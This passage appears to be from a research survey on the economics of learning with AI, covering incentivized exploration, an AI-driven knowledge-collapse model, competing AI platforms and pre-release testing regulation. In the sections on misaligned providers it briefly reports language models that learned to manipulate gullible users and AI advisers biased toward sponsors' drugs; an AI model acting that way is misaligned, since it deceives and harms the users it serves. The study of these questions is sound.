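After enough early failures, an option can't come to look best before the user leaves, even if it succeeds on every try, so that user gains nothing by trying it. Suppose users in the earlier example initially consider every success rate for B equally likely. After one failure, they estimate B's success rate at 1/3. A user with two choices has nothing to gain from trying B, because a success would raise the estimate only to 1/2, the same as A's. By the same reasoning, trying B after one failure is worthwhile only for a user with at least eleven choices left. Successive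 users with eleven choices each would try B again after one failure but not after two, so the chance of abandoning B at the outset falls from 20% to 4%.

The guaranteed minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially as m grows, but researchers don't know how quickly the actual chance falls. Failure also doesn't occur in some cases, such as when each option always gives the same result and users care only about the better of two tries. The first user will then try both options, and the shared record will show everyone which is better.

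### Restoring exploration by revealing less

A platform that sees every result can sometimes get users to explore by showing them less of the record. Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced this approach in 2014 and found the best policy for two options whose payoffs never vary, according to *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026). The platform gives each user only a recommendation, which must be incentive-compatible, meaning that following it is in the user's interest given what they know.

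Suppose option 1 is worth either 0.2 or 1, with equal probability, and option 2 is worth 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. Each option is worth the same to everyone. The first user takes option 1 because its expected value is higher, 0.6 compared with 0.5, and learns what it is worth. If it is worth 1 and later users can see that, they will all choose it too, and nobody will ever try option 2, although there is a 25% chance that it is worth twice as much.

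Now suppose the second user sees only a recommendation. The platform has announced that it will recommend option 2 whenever option 1 is worth 0.2, and with probability p when option 1 is worth 1. A user who receives this recommendation doesn't know what option 1 is worth. Following the recommendation gains them 0.3 on average if option 1 is worth 0.2 and loses them 0.5 if it is worth 1, so they should follow it if

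$$0.5 \times 0.3 \;\ge\; 0.5 \times p \times 0.5$$

The platform can therefore set p as high as 0.6, so it can send the second user to option 2 up to 60% of the time even when option 1 is worth 1.

The third user is easier to persuade, because a recommendation of option 2 may now mean that the second user found it was worth 2. The platform can send the third user to option 2 whenever the second didn't try it. After that, the platform knows both values and can recommend the better option to everyone else.

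| User | Expected reward if users see the record | Expected reward if users see only a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| Fourth and later | 0.825 | 0.95 |

### The price of the method

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extends the approach to noisy rewards and more than two options. Its algorithm's regret grows at the same rate as the regret of the best ordinary bandit algorithms, but with an added fixed amount that depends on users' initial beliefs. This amount can be arbitrarily large, even with two options. In the example above, if users had thought there was only a 1% chance that option 1 was worth 0.2, the platform could have sent the second user to option 2 at most 0.6% of the time when option 1 was worth 1.

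In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, Sellke and Slivkins (2020) measure how many users a platform needs before it has tried every option. In typical cases, this number grows polynomially with the number of options but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs. The platform can explore faster over time because what it learns from each experiment makes its next recommendation more persuasive, as with the third user. Once it has enough trials of every option, it can switch to Thompson sampling, and users will still have reason to follow its recommendations.

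Sellke and Slivkins show that a platform can get users to try an option only if there is some chance that each alternative is truly worth less than the option's initial expected value. If option 1 were certain to be worth at least 0.6, no recommendation could persuade a user to take option 2, which has an expected value of 0.5.

### Users with other sources of information

The method also relies on users not learning the results elsewhere. Chakarov and colleagues study users who may have information the platform doesn't know about, such as a friend's opinion of a restaurant. In one of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and option 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Half the users privately see the whole record.

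If option 1 turns out to be worth more than 0.4, the informed users will refuse option 2. The platform can't tell who is informed, so if it gives only recommendations that every user would want to follow, it can never explore option 2 in this case. If it accepts some refusals, it can keep recommending option 2, with a suitable probability, until an uninformed user tries it. The expected wait doesn't depend on the total number of users. But if every user sees the record, no message from the platform will persuade anyone to try option 2.

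Chakarov and colleagues also describe a case in which exploration succeeds if users always switch to a better option but fails if they don't switch for a small improvement. Real users often stick with what they know, so this limitation could matter even on a platform that controls all the information.

### Is it acceptable to withhold the record?

The second user in the table expects 0.60 from following the recommendation, but would have expected 0.75 after seeing the record. The platform therefore gets the user to experiment by withholding information the user would want.

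Mansour and colleagues argue that the method is fair because it doesn't lower anyone's expected reward below what they could get by ignoring the platform and relying on their initial beliefs. Ignoring the platform would also give the second user 0.60. They point out that the alternative of paying people to explore may attract an unrepresentative group, such as poorer patients in a medical trial, and that money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

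Doing no worse than someone with no information is a low standard for a platform that has the information. A stronger defence of giving only recommendations is that almost everyone gains in the long run. Someone who didn't know their place in the queue would prefer the platform that gives only recommendations, as long as at least five people were going to use it. But this is a reason to ask users for their agreement in advance. Mansour and colleagues note that medical trials are allowed, and even advised, to give participants only a recommendation. But people who join a trial, unlike most people who look up a restaurant, know that they are part of an experiment.

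Users also have to trust the platform to follow its announced rule. A platform that earns money from some options has a reason to recommend them even when the rule wouldn't, and users who can't see the record would find it hard to tell if it did.

### How AI advice can reduce public knowledge

In these models, every trial adds to the record automatically. In practice, working things out and telling others takes effort, and AI advice may give people less reason to make that effort. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could gradually destroy public knowledge.

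In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. That addition is too small to benefit the doctor personally, so they consider only the case in front of them. Leaving out terms they can't affect, they choose their effort e to maximise

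$$\Delta\, G(X)\, G(Y_0 + \lambda e + \tau) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

X is the precision of general knowledge, where precision is one divided by the variance of the remaining error. The precision of case knowledge is Y₀ + λe + τ, where Y₀ is the doctor's starting precision, λe is the precision gained through effort, and τ is the precision added by the AI's advice. G converts a precision into the probability of being close enough to the truth, Δ is the extra value of getting both right, and α determines how quickly effort becomes burdensome.

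Doctors put less effort into studying a case when AI advice is more precise, because they already understand the case better and so gain less from more study. Greater general knowledge about how to treat the disease increases their effort, because it makes understanding the case more useful.

General knowledge also becomes outdated, for example when new diseases appear. If I people pool what they learn, it changes from one period to the next according to

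$$X_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\Sigma^2 + \dfrac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t}}$$

where Σ² measures how fast the world changes and λ_G how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge.

### When does knowledge collapse?

A collapse in general knowledge can become self-reinforcing if people's effort responds strongly enough to what they gain from it. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response by the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), and find that self-reinforcing collapse is possible if ε is above 4. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the gain from effort is roughly proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). The effort needed to replace outdated knowledge is proportional to X². If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than the amount needed as X shrinks, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing.

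With an elasticity above 4, the outcome also depends on how precise the AI's advice is. If precision is below a certain threshold, a society keeps a healthy stock of general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. Above the threshold, it loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with. With an elasticity below 4, society recovers as long as it starts with some general knowledge, but more precise advice still leaves it with less. Under a mild further condition, increasing precision beyond some finite level lowers long-run welfare whether the elasticity is above or below 4.

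An elasticity of 4 is very high. If the gain from effort fell by half, people would reduce their effort by about 94%. However, the critical value is lower if contributions to public knowledge fall faster than effort does. For example, if halving effort cut those contributions to a quarter, the critical value would be 2.

During a collapse, the AI's advice remains as accurate as before but becomes useless, because in the model, knowledge of a particular case has no value without general knowledge, and the AI doesn't supply general knowledge. These assumptions are plausible for an assistant that interprets a patient's test results for a doctor who has to choose the treatment, but less plausible for one that also knows the medicine and can recommend a treatment.

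### Why better pooling helps

If more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to general knowledge. Effort then becomes more rewarding for everyone who comes later, so they contribute more too. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling always raises welfare in the healthy long-run state, and that it lets society tolerate more precise AI advice without general knowledge collapsing. But for large groups, the tolerable precision grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so each tenfold increase in size raises it by about the same amount.

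A shared record can stop people from experimenting when it replaces their own search, as reviews do when they tell a tourist where to eat. Other shared information makes a person's own search more useful, as general medical knowledge does for a doctor studying a patient.

Pooling beliefs through an AI can also make learning worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that trains on people's beliefs and then influences them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of situations. Separate systems trained on local or topic-specific data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

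*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* also considers a direct remedy, in which a regulator adds noise to AI advice. If general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first withholds all advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently limits how precise the advice can be. Like a platform that hides its record, this policy makes today's users worse informed to benefit later ones.

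### Criticisms of the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI may reduce contributions to public knowledge but argue that collapse is far from certain. They object that nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on, and that the model wrongly assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. They also criticise its fixed division between two kinds of knowledge and note that new technologies have long raised similar alarms. They consider it politically infeasible to make AI advice worse on purpose, and would rather improve the pooling of validated human knowledge.

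Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to partly address the objection about AI-generated knowledge. If AI steadily adds to the stock of general knowledge, the stock can no longer fall to zero, though more precise advice still lowers it. They expect such steady additions mainly in fields where a computer can check the results, such as formal proofs.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and produces general knowledge only as a by-product. Real societies include experienced people whose main work is to maintain and pass on knowledge, and Robbins compares them to the grandmothers who helped to raise children throughout human evolution. AI advice on particular cases doesn't remove their reason to do this. Robbins points out that their work would have the same mathematical effect as the steady flow from AI, so knowledge could not fall to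 zero. This is correct, but if only a few people do this work, the stock of knowledge could still settle at a very low level.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This supports the claim that AI advice reduces public contributions. But some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, and programmers may have used the time they saved to work on harder problems, which will also add to public knowledge. The decline also doesn't show how much the gain from asking in public had fallen, so we can't use it to judge whether the elasticity of effort is near 4.

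## How do competition and shared data change what AI developers try?

A user who gets a poor answer from one AI product can switch to another. The developer then loses both a customer and a source of data, because it learns mainly from its own users. Competition can therefore discourage a developer from experimenting, even if the experiments would improve its product. Most of what researchers know about this comes from theorems and simulations, and there is little direct evidence from AI firms.

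### Competing for the users a firm learns from

*Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) studies two firms that face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks a firm. The firm chooses an arm for that user, and only that firm sees the reward. Both firms commit to a learning algorithm before the first user arrives. Users know the algorithms and their own place in the queue, but not how earlier users fared.

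If every user picks the firm with the higher expected reward, neither firm can do better than to be greedy. In the reply-style example, suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the new style suits everyone, in which case it satisfies each user 80% of the time. Otherwise it suits no one and satisfies each user 20% of the time. One firm sends the standard reply, which satisfies a user with probability 0.5. The other plans to try the new style on its first user, which would succeed with probability 0.44, so the first user goes to the greedy firm. If the experimenting firm had run that trial, it could have kept the new style after a success and gone back to the standard reply after a failure. Its next user's chance of satisfaction would then have been 0.56 on average. The second user can work out that the trial never happened and also goes to the greedy firm, as does every later user.

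Firms that fall behind usually fare better than this in real markets, because some people pick a product without comparing it with others. In a second version of the model, a fixed share of users choose at random, so even a firm that has fallen behind keeps learning. After an initial learning phase, a firm with a much better algorithm wins all the users who don't choose at random. However, a rival can beat an exploring algorithm by copying it and making a small share of its choices greedily. The copy learns less from each user, but users expect slightly better results from it, so it attracts more of them.

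### What a head start is worth

*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) simulated a similar contest in which users judge firms by reputation. A firm's reputation was the average reward of its last 100 users, and each new user chose the firm with the better reputation. Each firm first served a group of users without competition, then the two firms competed for 2,000 users, choosing among ten arms. The researchers repeated each contest on 1,000 randomly drawn problems. The table shows the share of users that a firm using Thompson sampling won against a greedy firm.

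| Success rates of the ten arms | 20 earlier users each | 250 earlier users each | 500 earlier users each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often very low or very high | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 0.7, the rest at 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Thompson sampling learns more but often makes worse choices at first. With only 20 earlier users, it makes many of those worse choices while users are comparing the two firms. In the first row, one firm served all 2,000 users in at least half of the runs. Thompson sampling did well from the start in the last row, where no arm is bad enough to damage a firm's reputation much.

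A firm that enters the market first can explore before users have an alternative. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm a head start of 200 users on the type of problem in the first row. The next table shows the second firm's share of the users who arrived after it entered.

| Entrant's algorithm | Incumbent uses Thompson sampling | Incumbent explores at random 5% of the time | Incumbent is greedy |
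|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 8% | 17% |
| Random exploration 5% of the time | 5% | 25% | 23% |
| Greedy | 12% | 36% | 30% |

The incumbent does best with Thompson sampling whatever the entrant does, and the entrant does best by being greedy. Users also do better than when both firms start together, because most of them go to a firm that has explored properly. When every firm was greedy and all started together, adding more firms didn't help users and sometimes left them slightly worse off.

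The head start gives the incumbent both more data and an established reputation. To separate their effects, Aridor and colleagues reran the contest with one of them erased. Against an incumbent using Thompson sampling, a greedy entrant won 34% of users if the incumbent kept only its reputation and 15% if it kept only its data. When both firms started at the same time with 20 earlier users each, the greedy firm had won 69%. A lead of 200 users' worth of data is small compared with the 2,000 users still to come, but it grows because better choices attract more users, who provide more data.

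Competing firms do explore on purpose. Mansour and colleagues describe A/B tests as an industry standard, so the strictest version of the model is wrong to predict that competition stops deliberate exploration. The versions with random users or an incumbent fit better, and a firm can also limit the damage to its reputation by showing an experiment to only a few users. In its April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI favoured users' immediate reactions over its testers' doubts, but we can't tell from this episode how much of that was due to competition.

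### When users stay with one platform

The users in these models interact with a firm once, so they don't benefit from what it learns by serving them, as someone who uses the same assistant for a year would. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models users who stay with one platform and can benefit in this way. Two platforms each commit to a bandit algorithm, and then all the users choose a platform at the same time. In every round after that, each platform recommends an arm to each of its users and learns from their rewards. Users want the highest total reward, possibly giving less weight to later rounds. Platforms want as many users as possible, and judge an algorithm by the smallest number it might attract.

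With only one user, competition leads platforms to offer the best algorithm for that user. If a platform offered anything worse, its rival could win the user by offering the best one.

A large user base can make up for a poor algorithm. Suppose the best algorithm gives a user a total reward of 60 if they are alone on a platform and 90 if 100 users are on it, while a mediocre algorithm gives 50 and 70. If all 100 users are on a platform with the mediocre algorithm, a user who moves alone to a rival with the best one gets 60 instead of 70, so nobody moves. Each user would gain 20 if they all moved together, but the rival can't count on this, so it has no firm reason to offer the better algorithm.

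Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this market can settle at any level from 60 to 90. It can't settle lower, because users would then leave one by one. A new platform can win over an incumbent's users only if its algorithm serves a lone user better than the incumbent's serves many users. This favours whichever platform arrives first, even if its algorithm is poor.

If users care only about their first recommendation, the range shrinks to a single point, because nobody benefits from data that arrives later. Competition then works in the sense that each user gets the best available recommendation. The greedy outcome in Aridor and colleagues' model succeeds in the same sense, since it gives each user what they want on arrival. It fails only in that users as a group could have done better if some had accepted a worse result early on.

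### What happens if platforms share their data?

Regulators could try to remove the incumbent's advantage by requiring platforms to share data. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, a platform with a poor algorithm could then no longer rely on its large user base. But sharing also creates the free-riding problem, even though users choose platforms rather than individual experiments.

Suppose both platforms use the algorithm that would be best if all users cooperated, which requires everyone to do a fair share of the exploring. If one platform switched to an algorithm that explores a little less, users who moved there would give up less reward and still benefit from everyone else's trials through the shared data. The other platform would therefore lose its users. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the platforms can both settle on an algorithm only if users choosing their own algorithms would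 also settle on it.

They apply this to Bolton and Harris's problem with one safe and one risky arm. When users don't discount the future, the only outcome in which both platforms use the same algorithm leaves users better off than they would be alone, but worse off than under full cooperation. The loss can be large. In the earlier exponential-bandit example, each of five self-interested agents did barely better than an agent alone.

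Data sharing therefore helps if the market would otherwise settle near the bottom of its range, and hurts if it would have settled near the top. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that a regulator could do better by keeping data separate and steering the market towards a good outcome. The regulator would need to get many users to move together, which may be harder than arranging data sharing. The model also assumes that users can't switch platforms or use several at once. AI users often do both, which should make it easier for a better product to gain its first users.

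### Several misaligned models in place of one aligned model

The models so far assume that a firm only wants users. A firm may also care about what its users do, for example if it profits from some of their decisions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user can sometimes do well even if every available AI has such interests.

In their main example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's provider wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose the doctor must prescribe one of two drugs, and each provider values a prescription of its sponsor's drug at an extra 0.4. The biases then cancel out when the two providers' utilities are averaged, because the average is the patient's benefit, which is what the doctor wants, plus 0.2 whichever drug the doctor prescribes.

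The general condition, which Collina and colleagues call approximate market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's. If u(a, y) is the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is provider i's, there must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and a constant c such that, for every a and y,

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

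The user doesn't need to know the weights. In the model, each provider commits to a policy for how its AI will converse. The user knows these policies, talks to all the AIs and then acts. If a single aligned AI could have told her the best action, then in every equilibrium she is at most 2ε worse off than she would have been with that AI.

To prove this, suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor does worse than she would with an aligned adviser. Either provider could fix this by having its AI tell her which drug is best, and the result would be the same whichever one did so. Since this is an equilibrium, neither provider would gain from the change, so the average of their utilities wouldn't rise. But when the condition holds exactly, that average is the doctor's own utility plus a constant, so she wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse.

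Competition doesn't remove a bias that all the providers share. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, both providers still favour their own drugs, and neither favours leaving the patient untreated. The average now overstates the value of prescribing a drug by 0.2 compared with prescribing nothing. The best available constant leaves an error of 0.1, so the theorem allows the doctor to lose up to 0.2. Similarly, if every AI company gains when people spend more time with its product, adding companies won't cancel out that interest. The result also assumes each provider acts independently. Providers that colluded might agree to keep the doctor uninformed.

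Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic. In one experiment, they used a language model in place of a human to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They created up to 100 imperfect copies of the model by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies matched the original much better than the best single copy did. They found similar results with film ratings and with opinion surveys of real people. These experiments support the condition, but they don't show that AI companies would respond to one another as the theorem assumes.

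### One policy for everyone

A provider with many users may want different things from each of them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can adopt a separate policy for each user with providers that must use one policy for everybody. A company whose chatbot remembers its users can adopt separate policies, but a company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot.

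In a version of their main example, two users each need to know which of ten answers is right. Acting on the right answer is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0.2, and guessing is worth 0.1 on average. Two providers know the answer. The first gains 1/3 if user A acts on the right answer and 2/3 if user B does nothing. The second has the opposite preferences about the two users.

If each provider must treat both users alike, neither provider has a reason to reveal anything. The first provider would gain 1/3 from A but lose 2/3 from B if it told everyone the answer. Both users therefore do nothing and get 0.2, although either provider could have given them 1.

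With separate policies, the first provider can inform A without informing B, and the second can do the reverse. Both users then learn the answer. Each provider gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, but neither can avoid this by withholding the answer, because its rival would still provide it.

Collina and colleagues prove that personalisation protects users in this way in every equilibrium if each provider's utility is a sum of parts, one for each user, and each user's utility is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern them. With a single policy for all users, the same protection requires a stronger condition, that each provider's utility is close to a weighted combination of its users' utilities, with no negative weights. No provider then wants any user to do badly. If providers can also reveal everything they know, every user does well. In a test with opinion surveys, where demographic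 groups stood in for users and language models for providers, the approximation errors were about 40% larger under the stronger condition.

Personalisation could also help a provider exploit users. In the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, language models trained on ratings learned to manipulate only the few users who seemed gullible. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each user knows how every provider would treat them and picks the best one. It may therefore apply well to a programmer who can test the code an AI writes, but poorly to a lonely person choosing an AI companion.

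These results are compatible with the finding that competition can discourage exploration, because they concern providers that already have the information users need. Competition can give a provider a reason to share what it knows even if it doesn't encourage the provider to learn more.

### Harms that appear only after release

Some harms are hard to find before people use a product. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately was to "ship product and learn". In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote this remark and ask how much a developer should learn from a limited release before a general one.

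Their model has two periods. In the first, a developer can release its product to everyone or run a beta test, meaning a release to a limited number of users. In the second, it can release the product generally or withdraw it. The product may harm its users, and it may also harm other people, for example by making fraud easier. A beta test with n users produces information about these harms with probability

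$$\pi(n) = \begin{cases}(n/\kappa)^{\alpha} & \text{if } n < \kappa\\ 1 & \text{if } n \ge \kappa\end{cases}$$

where κ is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something, and α, which is less than 1, determines how much a small test can reveal. If κ is 10,000 and α is 1/2, a test with 100 users has a 10% chance of producing information, and one with 2,500 users has a 50% chance.

A developer has some reason to look for harm to its own users, because people pay less for a product they expect to harm them. Harm to others doesn't lower the price, so the developer ignores it. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers expect less harm from their products than the rest of society does.

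To see how these two problems interact, suppose a general release earns the developer 100 per period, which is also what the product is worth to users. If the product is dangerous, a general release also causes 1,000 of harm to other people per period. Society thinks the chance that it is dangerous is 20%, and the developer thinks it is 5%. For simplicity, assume that either a test on 1% of users or a general release is certain to reveal whether the product is dangerous. The table shows the expected total over both periods.

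| | Release at once | Test on 1% of users first |
|---|---|---|
| Society | −20 | 79 |
| Developer that pays nothing for harm to others | 200 | 101 |
| Developer that pays a tax equal to the actual harm | 145 | 95.5 |

Society would much rather have the test, but the developer prefers to release at once. This holds even if the developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, because the amount it expects to pay is only a quarter of the loss society expects.

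A regulator could make this developer test first by charging four times the actual harm. But the regulator can't observe what a developer believes. If another developer and society both thought a product had a 5% chance of being dangerous, releasing it at once would be best for society, but the same tax would still make that developer test first. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes based on expected harm also fail in general, because how much a developer wants to test depends partly on what it expects to find, which the regulator doesn't know either.

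The proposed solution is for the regulator to control the release directly, in two stages. It first either allows a general release or requires a beta test. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or have it withdrawn. In the example, the regulator would require the test and approve the product only if it proved safe. The developer's beliefs no longer matter, because the regulator doesn't rely on the developer to weigh the harm.

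But the regulator's own beliefs then matter even more. If it greatly overestimates the danger, it will delay useful products. The proof that the policy is best for society assumes that society's estimate of the risk is the right one to use. A small test must also be able to reveal the harm. A test on 1% of users may show whether a model helps people commit fraud, but probably not whether it gradually polarises a country's politics. The model includes the extreme case in which κ is the whole population and only a general release is sure to produce information.

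Financial regulators already use a similar approach. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "sandboxes" in 2015, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. The clearest example from an AI firm is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as the kind of limited release their model predicts. It shows that a developer may test without being forced to, but not that developers test as much as society would want.

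### When one firm's release endangers everyone

A firm can also learn about a risk by watching a rival release a similar product first. Whether this makes the firm more cautious depends on who suffers if something goes wrong.

Suppose two firms have similar models, with a 5% chance that both are dangerous. If the models are safe, the first firm to release gains 30 and the second gains 20. If they are dangerous, the first release causes a loss of 200, and the second firm cancels its release. In one version of this example, only the firm that released its model bears the loss. In another, the release causes a catastrophe and each firm loses 200.

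| | Only the first firm bears the loss | Both firms bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release first | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Let the rival release first | 19 | 9 |

In the first case, each firm would rather let the other go first, as in the free-riding models. In the second, waiting offers no protection, so each firm would rather be first. A firm that is sure its rival will release prefers to go first however likely the catastrophe is, because it would suffer the loss either way and going first gives it a chance at the larger gain.

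If the firm can see that its rival is holding back, it can avoid the catastrophe by holding back too, and it prefers to do so if the chance of danger is above about 13%. For both firms to keep holding back, they need to be able to see each other's preparations for a release, because news of the release itself may come too late.

Even then, 13% is far more risk than the public would probably accept, because the firms don't count everyone else's losses. A regulator that counted those losses could require a beta test before either firm released its model, but this would help only if the test couldn't cause the catastrophe.
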